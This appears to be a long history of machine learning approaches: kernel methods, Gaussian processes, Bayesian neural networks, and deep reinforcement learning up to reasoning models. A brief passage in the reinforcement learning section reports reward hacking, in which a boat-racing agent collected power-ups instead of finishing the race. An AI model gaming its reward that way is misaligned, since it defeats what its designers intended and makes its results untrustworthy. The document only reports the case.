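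### The wagers of 1995

In March 1995 Vapnik and Larry Jackel, who led the Bell Labs group, made two bets with each other, each for a fancy dinner. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would have a quantitative explanation of why big neural networks trained on large datasets work so well, and he lost. Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would still use neural networks like those of 1995, and he lost too. *Support Vector Machines*, a blog history by darktonystark, names LeCun as the witness to the second bet and doesn't mention the first.

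Vapnik clearly lost the bet, because convolutional networks still held the record on the NIST digits in 2005. But he was nearly right about which methods researchers would favor. LeCun told Mitchell that everybody in the community had lost interest in neural networks by 1998, and that conferences mostly rejected papers about them until around 2007. In 2005, seven years before AlexNet, an observer could reasonably have thought that Vapnik had the stronger argument.

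Two bets are a tiny sample, but few people knew more about these two methods than Vapnik and Jackel, and each erred in favour of the approach he preferred. Jackel's mistake also mattered less than it must have seemed at the time, since neural networks later overtook kernel methods without the theory he expected.

### The cost of comparing everything with everything

Training a kernel machine on n examples involves comparing every example with every other, which produces an n × n table of numbers. For the 7,300 postal digits, the table has 53 million entries. For a million examples, it has a trillion entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes each, more than a thousand times the memory of one of the graphics cards that trained AlexNet. Because the table is symmetric, storing half of it would be enough. Standard methods for solving the problem exactly take on the order of n³ steps, or 10¹⁸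 for a million examples. Ten times as much data therefore requires a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the arithmetic, whereas one pass of neural network training takes ten times as long.

Boser and colleagues already avoided holding the whole table in memory by training on the data in chunks and keeping only the support vectors from each chunk. But the number of support vectors tends to grow with the data. Cortes and Vapnik's ten NIST boundaries had 18,162 support vectors in total. Comparing a new image of 784 pixels with all of them takes about 14 million multiplications, against roughly 400,000 for LeNet-5. A colleague, Chris Burges, later compressed the machine to 650,000 multiplications at the same error rate. The computation needed for training was harder to reduce. *Trading Convexity for Scalability* describes one approach, which sped up support vector machines by giving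 up convexity, the property that had made them attractive.

The ImageNet contest shows how the size of the kernel table limited kernel methods in practice. The winners in 2010, from NEC and the University of Illinois, and in 2011, from Xerox, used support vector machines without the kernel trick. A kernel table for 1.2 million photographs would have had 1.4 trillion entries. Both teams instead calculated long lists of hand-designed features for each image and separated the images using a flat boundary with a wide margin.

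### Features chosen in advance

Support vector machines had a second weakness that faster computers would not have fixed. The user chooses the features before training, by choosing the kernel, and training only decides how to weight them. LeCun called kernel methods "merely glorified template matching", since they compare a new image with stored ones and add up the similarities. A cat in the corner of a photograph overlaps very little with a stored cat in the centre, but a neural network with several layers can learn features that respond to both.

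Kernel researchers answered that, in theory, a suitable kernel can approximate any function given enough examples. LeCun (2007) replied in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* that this doesn't establish how many examples or how large a machine is needed, and gave an experiment as evidence. The task was to recognise off-centre toys against cluttered backgrounds in stereo pairs of photographs, after training on 291,600 examples. A support vector machine working from the pixels got 43.3 percent wrong, and a convolutional network got 7.8 percent wrong. When LeCun replaced the network's last layer with a support vector machine trained on the features the other layers had learned, the error fell to 5.9 percent.

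This is strong evidence about the cause, because the same kind of classifier did badly on raw pixels but better than the network itself on learned features. However, the evidence came from an advocate of neural networks, and a vision specialist would have given the support vector machine hand-designed features instead of pixels. In later ImageNet results, hand-designed features did ten points worse than learned ones. LeCun (2008), in *End-to-End Learning*, made the same objection to Gaussian processes, a Bayesian relative of the support vector machine.

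### Attempts at a return

The first problem to be solved was how much computation and memory kernels need. In 2007 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht showed that a modest number of random features can approximate a kernel. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency, and the dot product of two examples' features is close to the kernel value. With 10,000 such features, a million examples need a table of 10 billion numbers instead of a trillion, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples. But the features are still fixed in advance, so the method makes kernel machines more efficient but no better at recognising photographs.

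A more ambitious attempt derived the kernel from neural networks. For a given input, the output of a network with random starting weights has a slope with respect to each weight. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their lists of slopes. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that this kernel changes less during training as the network gets wider, and that an infinitely wide network is exactly a kernel machine. This raised the possibility that deep learning had been a kernel method all along, and that training a network was at bottom a convex problem.

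Researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten categories. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues classified 77 percent of the test images correctly with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, about 6 points less than an ordinary network of the same design. Later that year an overlapping group reached 89 percent with a related kernel and some extra image processing, which matched AlexNet, a neural network from seven years earlier. In 2023 Ben Adlam and colleagues at Google spread the calculation over many graphics cards and reached 91.2 percent, still short of the 93 percent that neural networks had reached in 2015. The kernels' lag had therefore grown from seven years to at least eight, even with far more hardware. Kernels did better when data were scarce. In tests by Arora's group with at most 640 training images, the kernel beat a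 standard modern network by 1 to 3 points.

The gap suggests that real networks gain something from changing their features during training, which infinitely wide ones cannot do. Recursive feature machines, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024, add this ability to a kernel machine:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel machine, which treats all inputs as equally important when it measures how far apart two examples are.
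2. At each training example, work out how steeply the prediction changes with each input, and average these slopes (strictly, their products in pairs) over all the examples.
3. Use the averages to stretch the inputs that matter and shrink those that don't, then fit the machine again with the new distances, and repeat.

For instance, if the right answer depends on only one of two inputs, a few rounds shrink the other almost to nothing. The procedure needs no backpropagation. Its best results are on tables, such as medical or financial records with one row per case. In 2025 Belkin's group introduced xRFM, which first splits a large table into smaller groups of similar rows so that no kernel matrix gets too big. Compared with 31 other methods, it had the best overall results on 100 datasets that required predicting a number and was competitive on 200 that required predicting a category.

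Kernel methods are thus again close to the best methods for tabular data, and they remain a sensible choice for small datasets. They have not returned to the frontier for images or text, where the leading systems are all neural networks. In those fields, researchers now mostly apply them to features that a network has already learned, as in LeCun's toy experiment. Belkin's group, for example, has used recursive feature machines to find the patterns of activity inside large language models that correspond to particular concepts, and then strengthen or weaken those concepts in the models' answers.

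## Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

In the early 1990s, while Bell Labs was developing the support vector machine, a few researchers were trying to make neural networks Bayesian. Their work also revived an older statistical method, the Gaussian process. Both methods soon ranked among the best on small datasets, but neither has reached frontier parity. They are the closest machine learning predecessors of Scientist AI, which also aims at an approximate posterior.

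### Probabilities for functions

A Gaussian process gives probabilities to whole functions, such as all the ways in which the gold content of rock could vary along a line. Before any data arrive, the value at each place has a bell-shaped distribution, and the values at any set of places vary together in a way that a kernel specifies. The kernel C(x, x′) gives the covariance of the values at x and x′, which is usually high for places close together. Observations then rule out the functions that don't fit them. The functions that remain also follow a Gaussian process, so the prediction at a new place x is a bell curve with

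mean = kᵀK⁻¹y

variance = C(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the observed values, K is the table of covariances between all pairs of observed places, and k lists the covariances between the new place and the observed ones.

Suppose the variance before drilling is 1 everywhere and the covariance halves with every kilometre of distance. Drillers take samples at 0 km and 2 km and find gold levels 1 and 2 units above the regional average. The prediction for a spot at 1 km works as follows:

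1. The two holes are 2 km apart, so their covariance is 0.25, and the rows of K are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1).
2. The new spot is 1 km from each hole, so k is (0.5, 0.5).
3. K⁻¹k is the pair of weights that solves w₁ + 0.25w₂ = 0.5 and 0.25w₁ + w₂ = 0.5. Both weights are 0.4.
4. The mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2.
5. The variance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6, which is a standard deviation of 0.77.

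At 5 km, well beyond the second hole, the same formulas give a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The bell curve is wide because we have learned almost nothing about that spot from drilling. Support vector machines don't provide this measure of uncertainty.

With n observations, step 3 means solving n equations in n unknowns, so the amount of arithmetic grows as n³, as it does for support vector machines. Williams and Rasmussen wrote in *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (1996) that a workstation could handle a few hundred data points. Going from 300 points to the 1.2 million photographs of the ImageNet contest would multiply the arithmetic by 64 billion.

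### Averaging over networks

A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over all settings of its weights and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For example, suppose only three settings are still plausible after training, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For an unusual scan, these settings give tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The Bayesian answer is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.71. Ordinary training would have kept only the first setting, which gives 0.9.

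Realistic networks have far too many possible weight settings to average over exactly. David MacKay's 1992 paper on a practical Bayesian framework for backpropagation networks used the Laplace approximation, which trains one network as usual, measures how sharply the penalty rises around the final weights, and fits a bell curve there. This takes little computation, but it ignores every good setting outside that one region. Variational inference, a later alternative, also uses a simple distribution such as a bell curve, but uses gradient descent to move and reshape it until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows.

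Radford Neal, then a doctoral student in Toronto, chose Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more faithful but much slower method that physicists had introduced in 1987. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a frictionless surface that is low where the posterior is high. The computer gives the particle a random push, simulates its movement in many small steps, and usually accepts its final position as the next sample. After enough repetitions, the samples represent the posterior, and the network's prediction is the average over them. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, called this averaging "computationally very demanding".

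Neal (1994) also connected the two methods, showing in a technical report that a network with one hidden layer and suitable random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the hidden layer grows infinitely wide. For such a network, the formulas for the mean and variance can replace the sampling of weights. Spatial statisticians had long used Gaussian processes, but Neal later noted that hardly anyone had used them as a general method of regression, the prediction of numbers from data. Williams and Rasmussen took them up for that purpose.

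### Successes on small datasets

Williams and Rasmussen first tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 200 training examples. On an error scale where about 1.0 is the best possible, their Gaussian process scored 1.126, MacKay's network 1.146 and Neal's 1.094. They also summarised a comparison on five real datasets with 80 to 256 training examples each. Neal's kind of Bayesian network came first, the Gaussian process second and ensembles of ordinary networks third, ahead of MacKay's approximation. Williams and Rasmussen had not yet checked whether these differences were statistically significant. Sampling for the Gaussian process took up to an hour per dataset.

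The method's oldest success is in geostatistics, where it is called kriging, after the South African mining engineer Danie Krige. Geologists use it to map a deposit from a limited number of drill holes, much as in the example above.

Bayesian optimisation, which dates from the 1970s, uses the predictions to choose the next experiment. A simple rule is to try the place where the mean plus two standard deviations is highest. In the gold example this sum is 2.75 at 1 km and 2.23 at 5 km, so the next hole goes at 1 km. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in 2012, the same year as AlexNet, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams used Gaussian processes to choose settings, such as the step size, for other learning algorithms, and got better results than experts who tuned by hand.

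### Why the successes did not spread

In all these applications data are scarce, because each data point requires a drill hole, a laboratory experiment or a full training run. Scarce data leave many hypotheses plausible, so averaging over them helps a lot, and the exact n³ calculation is feasible with a few hundred points. Image and language tasks have millions of examples, which leave less uncertainty to average over, at least for inputs like those in the training data, and make the exact calculation impossible.

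Gaussian processes also share the main weakness of support vector machines on photographs, which is that they don't learn features from the data. Bayesian neural networks do learn features, but they lose another advantage of Bayesian methods, the ability to express existing knowledge in a prior. Neal pointed out in 1994 that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to anything people know about a problem. The doctoral thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) makes the same point and adds that ordinary training works well with large networks and datasets, while Bayesian inference does not.

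Faster computers did not help Bayesian neural networks catch up as they had helped ordinary ones. When GPUs arrived, computer vision relied on hand-designed features that gained little from extra computation, so neural networks could overtake them. Bayesian neural networks compete with ordinary neural networks, which gain just as much from a faster chip. If a Bayesian method needs 50 times as much computation, its users could instead have trained a much larger ordinary network. Epoch AI estimated that training computation doubled every six months after 2010. At that pace, a factor of 50 equals almost three years of growth, and the Bayesian method stays that far behind until somebody reduces the factor.

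The field's priorities may also have contributed. In *Position*, a joint statement by 25 researchers, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) complain that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy on large image and text datasets and neglects uncertainty. A method whose main advantage is better uncertainty estimates gains little on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

### A million data points

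Two experiments have tested how far exact or nearly exact Bayesian calculations can go with modern hardware. In *Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points*, Wang, Pleiss and colleagues (2019) raised the practical limit for exact Gaussian processes from about ten thousand points to over a million. One obstacle had been storing the table K, as with support vector machines. Wang and colleagues avoided storing it by using conjugate gradients. This method starts from a guess at K⁻¹y, multiplies the guess by K, and uses the difference between the result and y to improve the guess, repeating until the difference is small enough. Each round needs K only for a multiplication, so the eight GPUs that shared the rows could compute a few at a time, use them and discard them.

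The largest dataset, on household electricity use, had 1,311,539 training points with nine inputs each. Training the exact method took 72 minutes and a one-off calculation took another 3.4 hours, after which a single GPU made a thousand predictions in under a second. The typical error was 0.055 standard deviations of the quantity being predicted. A popular approximation, which summarises the data with 1,024 representative points, had an error of 0.084 and took six hours to train. The exact method had lower errors than two such approximations on ten of 12 datasets. Wang and colleagues also trained it on subsets of three datasets, where it did better with less than a quarter of the training data than the approximations did with all of it.

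The results for the predicted probabilities were less impressive, which is awkward for a method whose selling point is its measure of uncertainty. On seven of the 12 datasets, at least one approximation gave the correct answers a higher probability than the exact method. On the electricity data, this is probably because Wang and colleagues imposed a minimum noise level to keep the calculation stable, which made the bell curves too wide.

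The comparison also did not include neural networks. By 2019 exact Gaussian processes could handle about as many examples as AlexNet had seven years earlier, but each example had only nine numbers, while each of AlexNet's photographs had about 150,000. *gp2Scale* (Noack, Risser and colleagues, 2025) has since gone beyond 10 million points. Its kernels set the covariance between distant points to exactly zero, so the computer can skip most of the table. This extends the method to larger datasets of the kind it already handled well, but the features are as fixed as before.

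### Sixty million passes through the data

The second experiment, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), applied Neal's method to a modern network, regardless of how much compute it took. Researchers had spent years developing approximations to the posterior that need less compute, but as far as Izmailov and colleagues knew, nobody had checked them against the true posterior on a practical network.

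They used a 20-layer convolutional network and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. They spread the images over 512 of Google's TPUs, chips made for machine learning. Each small step of the simulated particle required the slopes for all the images, and each sample took 70,248 steps. The team ran three separate simulations, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, for a total of 720. The simulations took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data. Training AlexNet took about 90 passes through a larger dataset.

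The table compares the result with methods that need less computation. The third column shows how often each method's top answer matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's, and the last column shows accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other damage.

| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% (between runs) | 70.9% |
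| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent with momentum and a cycling step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |

On clean images, the Bayesian network beat the ordinary one by six points, so averaging over the posterior helps. But most of this benefit was available with far less computation. Noisy gradient descent adds random disturbances to ordinary training, which keep the weights moving among good settings so that the computer can collect samples of them. It needed 10,000 passes, about 6,000 times fewer than the Bayesian network, and scored 0.3 points lower. An ensemble, which averages ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights, scored 1.1 points below the Bayesian network.

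However, the methods that use less compute did not reproduce the posterior. Their probabilities differed noticeably from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and variational inference, the standard Bayesian approximation, was further off than the ensemble, which most researchers do not count as Bayesian. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well. This is a problem for anyone who wants the posterior itself, for instance to decide whether an action is safe, because checking a method against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes too much compute on larger networks.

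The exact method also had the lowest accuracy on damaged images. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the model's assumptions hold, including the assumption that new images resemble the training images. More faithful inference does not correct a wrong assumption, and in this experiment it made the effects worse. The exact posterior was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but much worse than a specialised detector that uses no posterior. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the three scored 0.88, 0.85 and 0.99 respectively at telling house numbers from the training photographs.

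The study settled one dispute in favour of the Bayesians. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported that Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones unless researchers artificially sharpened the posterior, which suggested that the unsharpened posterior was not useful. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. Such copies are hard to fit into Bayes' rule, which would treat them as independent evidence, so the 512-chip experiment left them out. But augmentation was the most valuable single improvement in Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader, and AlexNet depended on it. Its absence helps explain why the most computationally intensive Bayesian network of its time got 89.6 percent on a benchmark where ordinary networks had reached 93 percent six years earlier.

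### The case for a late rise

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that large language models have made Bayesian methods more necessary. In one example, Microsoft's Bing Chat wrongly confirmed that the chemical formula for sulfuric acid was osmium tetroxide and said it was 100 percent confident. They also point out that companies often adapt large models to specialized tasks with little data, where Bayesian methods have always done well. They accept that adoption has been "sluggish" and blame mainly the computation required. To reduce it, they suggest treating only part of a network as uncertain.

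Most recent work at larger scale follows that suggestion. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) applies variational inference to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a trained language model to a new task. *Variational Routing* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers all 305 million weights of an image model, but it starts from weights found by ordinary training, because training such a network from scratch is very difficult.

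Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, are more ambitious and expect sampling to replace the cheaper approximations. Sampling used to cost 10 or 100 times as much as ordinary training. They report that it now costs about the same again, provided that each run starts from an already trained network. Their best evidence comes from four experiments:

| Network | Weights sampled | Compared with | Result of sampling |
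|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 11 million | Ensemble | Accuracy 91% against 90%, better probabilities |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Ensemble | Same accuracy (77%), better probabilities |
| Convolutional network | 73 million | One network with averaged weights | Much better probabilities |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Ordinary training | Better at noticing unfamiliar text (0.95 against 0.80), worse at predicting English |

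These gains are real, but the two comparisons with an ensemble used networks of at most 22 million weights, about a third of AlexNet's size, and improved accuracy by at most one point. In the language model, sampling covered less than 3 percent of the weights. Prediction is also still computationally demanding, because every sample is a separate network that has to process each input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this makes prediction up to 1,000 times as demanding, even when several processors share the work. They hope to compress many samples into a few. They also argue that a company able to train a model as large as GPT-5 can afford to store many copies of it. That is probably true, but the company would also have to run those copies for every word the system generates for every user.

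### The case against

Sceptics can argue that ensembles and scale already provide most of the benefits claimed for Bayesian methods. Papamarkou and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can beat an ensemble. They also concede that if measuring uncertainty costs much more than ordinary training, the money might be better spent on a more accurate model.

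The argument from scale is strongest for language. The basic training objective of a language model already rewards accurate probabilities, since the average of −log *p* is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Much of the uncertainty about the next word is also in the language itself. Even a perfect posterior over the weights would not show how a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" will continue. Averaging over weights addresses only the uncertainty that comes from having seen too little data. Sommer and Rügamer accept that its value for open-ended text is still unclear, and see more promise where a language model chooses between fixed options, as in medical triage.

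Present evidence supports the sceptics on accuracy. Bayesian networks have beaten ensembles by only about a point, on small networks, and often with much more computation. The sceptics' case is weaker for unfamiliar situations, where a model can be confidently wrong and more training data of the usual kind may not help. But the results on damaged images show that even an exact posterior over weights does not guarantee that a network will avoid overconfidence in those situations.

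Bayesian methods might instead rise late through the incumbent's own tools, ordinary neural networks. Suppose a programmer simulates tosses of millions of coins, one in ten of which has two heads, and trains an ordinary network to predict each coin's next toss from its previous ones. After three heads in a row, the answer that minimises the average penalty is the Bayesian one, a 74 percent chance of another head. The network can learn to give this answer without representing a posterior over its weights. *Universal priors* (2026) tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on statistical problems simple enough to solve exactly, and the trained network came very close to the exact Bayesian answers. This route avoids both the n³ calculation and the thousand copies, because the heavy computation is all done in ordinary training. Its weakness is that the simulated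 problems serve as the prior, and nobody knows how to simulate a fair sample of everything a general system might have to reason about.

Researchers in the field are unsure of its place. Fortuin's *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI* summarises a November 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that considered what Bayesian methods are still for. A workshop in October 2025 took up the question again under the same title.

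By the end of 2026, Bayesian neural networks had gone 34 years since MacKay's paper without reaching parity, and Gaussian processes had gone 30 years since the first comparison on real datasets. Neither method has led on images, speech or language, so they count as an unfinished case with a maturation time of more than 30 years, compared with 23 years for neural networks. A forecaster who regards regression on 200 examples as a major task could instead say that both methods reached parity by 1996.

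## Deep reinforcement learning from Atari games to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning with neural networks first worked in 1992, the year of MacKay's paper on Bayesian networks, and for most of the next three decades it remained a method for games and simulated robots. It reached the frontier in 2024 as an extra stage in training language models, not as a replacement for them. Bengio wants Scientist AI to do without that stage because reinforcement learning trains systems to pursue goals.

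### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions without being told which ones are right. Its only feedback is a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. The reward often comes late. A backgammon player makes dozens of moves before the game ends, and the result doesn't show which of them were good.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins published in 1989, deals with the delay by keeping an estimate for every action in every situation. Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, if it acts as well as possible from then on. After each step, the agent corrects the estimate:

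new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose an agent in a maze has an estimate of 5 for turning right. It turns right, collects 1 point and reaches a junction where the best action has an estimate of 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the update works as follows:

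1. The reward plus the discounted value of the junction is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
2. The old estimate was 5, so it was too low by 5.
3. The new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5.

Over many attempts, a reward at the exit of the maze raises the estimated value of the last move first, then of the move before it, and so on back to the entrance.

The agent must also find the reward before it can learn from it. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover a better one, so the usual practice is to take a random action some of the time. But if random actions almost never lead to a reward, the agent has nothing to learn from. This is called the exploration problem, and it held reinforcement learning back for decades.

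Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table, which would be far too large for a video game. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their program the last four screens of a game, each 84 by 84 pixels. Even if every pixel were only black or white, the number of possible inputs would have about 8,500 digits. A deep network can replace the table by taking the screens as input and returning one estimate for each joystick action. Gradient descent reduces the squared gap between the estimate and the corrected value (10 in the maze example). Similar screens give similar outputs, so the network can estimate values for new screens. It also learns features from the pixels, whereas people had to design the features for earlier programs.

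### A success that did not spread

A much smaller network had already learned to play backgammon well. Tesauro (1992), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained it with a relative of Q-learning that estimates the outcome from each position and moves that estimate towards the estimate for the next position. The network played both sides and started with random weights, so early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as his previous program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

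With some hand-designed features added, the program became TD-Gammon. In 1991 it lost to world-class players by about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a later version lost a 40-game session against a former world champion by a single point. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different opening move, top players gave up one that had been standard for 30 years.

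Attempts to repeat this in chess, checkers and Go were disappointing. A straightforward adaptation to a small Go board needed 659,000 training games to narrowly beat a weak public program. Mnih and colleagues recall a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon. Tesauro himself had pointed out a good reason to think so. Dice constantly push the players into new positions, which solves much of the exploration problem. Without dice, a program that plays itself can settle into a narrow set of positions and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work there.

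Theoretical work also discouraged researchers by showing that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates move further and further from the correct values and never settle. Most of the field switched to linear formulas, which had better guarantees, much as the rest of machine learning was turning to support vector machines.

### Atari, Go and Dota

In 2013, a year after AlexNet, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind returned to neural networks to play Atari games. Consecutive screens of a game are nearly identical, which makes training unstable, so they stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples from them. This technique, called experience replay, dates from well before 2013. They trained a separate network on each of seven games, using the same design and settings. The networks beat all previous learning methods on six of the games and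 a human expert on three.

Two years later the team had extended the test to 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the network outperformed earlier methods on 43 of them. On more than half of the 49, it scored above 75 percent of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. A few games remained very hard, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. Hosu and Rebedea got much better results on that game by starting the program from positions that human players had reached (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, 2016). A DeepMind system did not succeed across a full set of 57 games until 2020. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes that success to an added controller that managed the learning.

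Go was a harder target, with about 250 possible moves per turn. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built AlphaGo in stages:

1. A network learned to predict the moves of human players from 30 million positions, and got 57 percent right.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves of the winning side more likely. The copy then beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
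3. Another network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.
4. During a match, a search program used the networks to look ahead.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, which people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Reinforcement learning contributed less than news coverage suggested. Silver and colleagues found that the network trained to imitate humans was better at proposing moves during the search than the copy improved by reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. The improved copy was more useful for training the program to judge who was winning.

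By 2019 reinforcement learning had also produced expert players of complicated video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they used existing techniques at an unprecedented scale. Training took ten months and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours). The program then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games before the end. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

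### Doubts in 2018

Between AlphaGo and Dota, Google researcher Alex Irpan published the best-known critique of the field, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He believed the method could work eventually, but when people asked whether it would solve their problem, he told them it wouldn't.

One complaint about deep reinforcement learning was that it needed too much experience. The table shows how long Atari programs had to play before their median score over 57 games matched a human's. Irpan took the figures from *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to the 2015 network.

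| Program | Frames of play | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| Atari network (2015) | Not reached after 200 million | More than 926 |
| Best program before *Rainbow* | 70 million | 324 |
| *Rainbow* (2017) | 18 million | 83 |

Most people pick up one of these games within minutes. Kumaran and Hassabis fairly replied that a person already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas the network starts with only pixels. But this also means the method lacked the prior knowledge that helps people learn so quickly.

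Training was also unreliable. Irpan used a standard algorithm to balance a simulated pendulum, a tiny problem with three inputs and one output. Three of ten runs that differed only in their random seed failed, and the field counted that as working. A researcher has to repeat a failed run many times to tell whether the cause was a bug, a bad setting or bad luck.

Programs also learned to earn rewards without doing the intended task. In a boat-racing game, one learned to collect power-ups because that scored more than finishing the race. Irpan could find only two cases in which deep reinforcement learning had practical value for a business, both at Google, and noted that other methods often did better when the aim was simply to solve the problem. Boston Dynamics' robots, for instance, did not use deep reinforcement learning.

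The successes of 2019 were consistent with all of this. Irpan had listed conditions that made success more likely, including nearly unlimited simulated experience, a simplified version of the problem, a program that can play against itself, and a clear reward. Dota 2 met all of these conditions once OpenAI had restricted the characters and added rewards for intermediate achievements, but most of the useful work outside games does not.

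Meanwhile, language models improved quickly with little help from reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls 2018–2023 the era of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Much of the progress from OpenAI's first GPT model to GPT-4 came from using a million times more computation for this stage.

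### Rewards from human preferences

Reinforcement learning entered language models through work on a different problem, which was how to reward behaviour that people recognise but cannot define. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The people chose the clip they preferred, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices:

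P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the reward model gives to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 0.73. The penalty is −log *p*, as in language modelling, so it is 0.31 if they choose that clip and 1.31 otherwise. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model in place of a game score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, because people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

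Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, which was good at continuing text but often failed to follow users' requests. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model was trained to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

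The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Part of this gain came from imitating the written answers rather than from reinforcement learning. The model also improved more in usefulness than in ability. On some standard tests, the reinforcement learning stage made it slightly worse until the team mixed in further training on ordinary text prediction. Still, OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later in 2022, which made reinforcement learning a normal part of building a chatbot.

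### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make a language model, o1, more capable. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and training rewarded the reasoning that worked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming and among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, o1 answered 74 percent of the 2024 AIME questions correctly.

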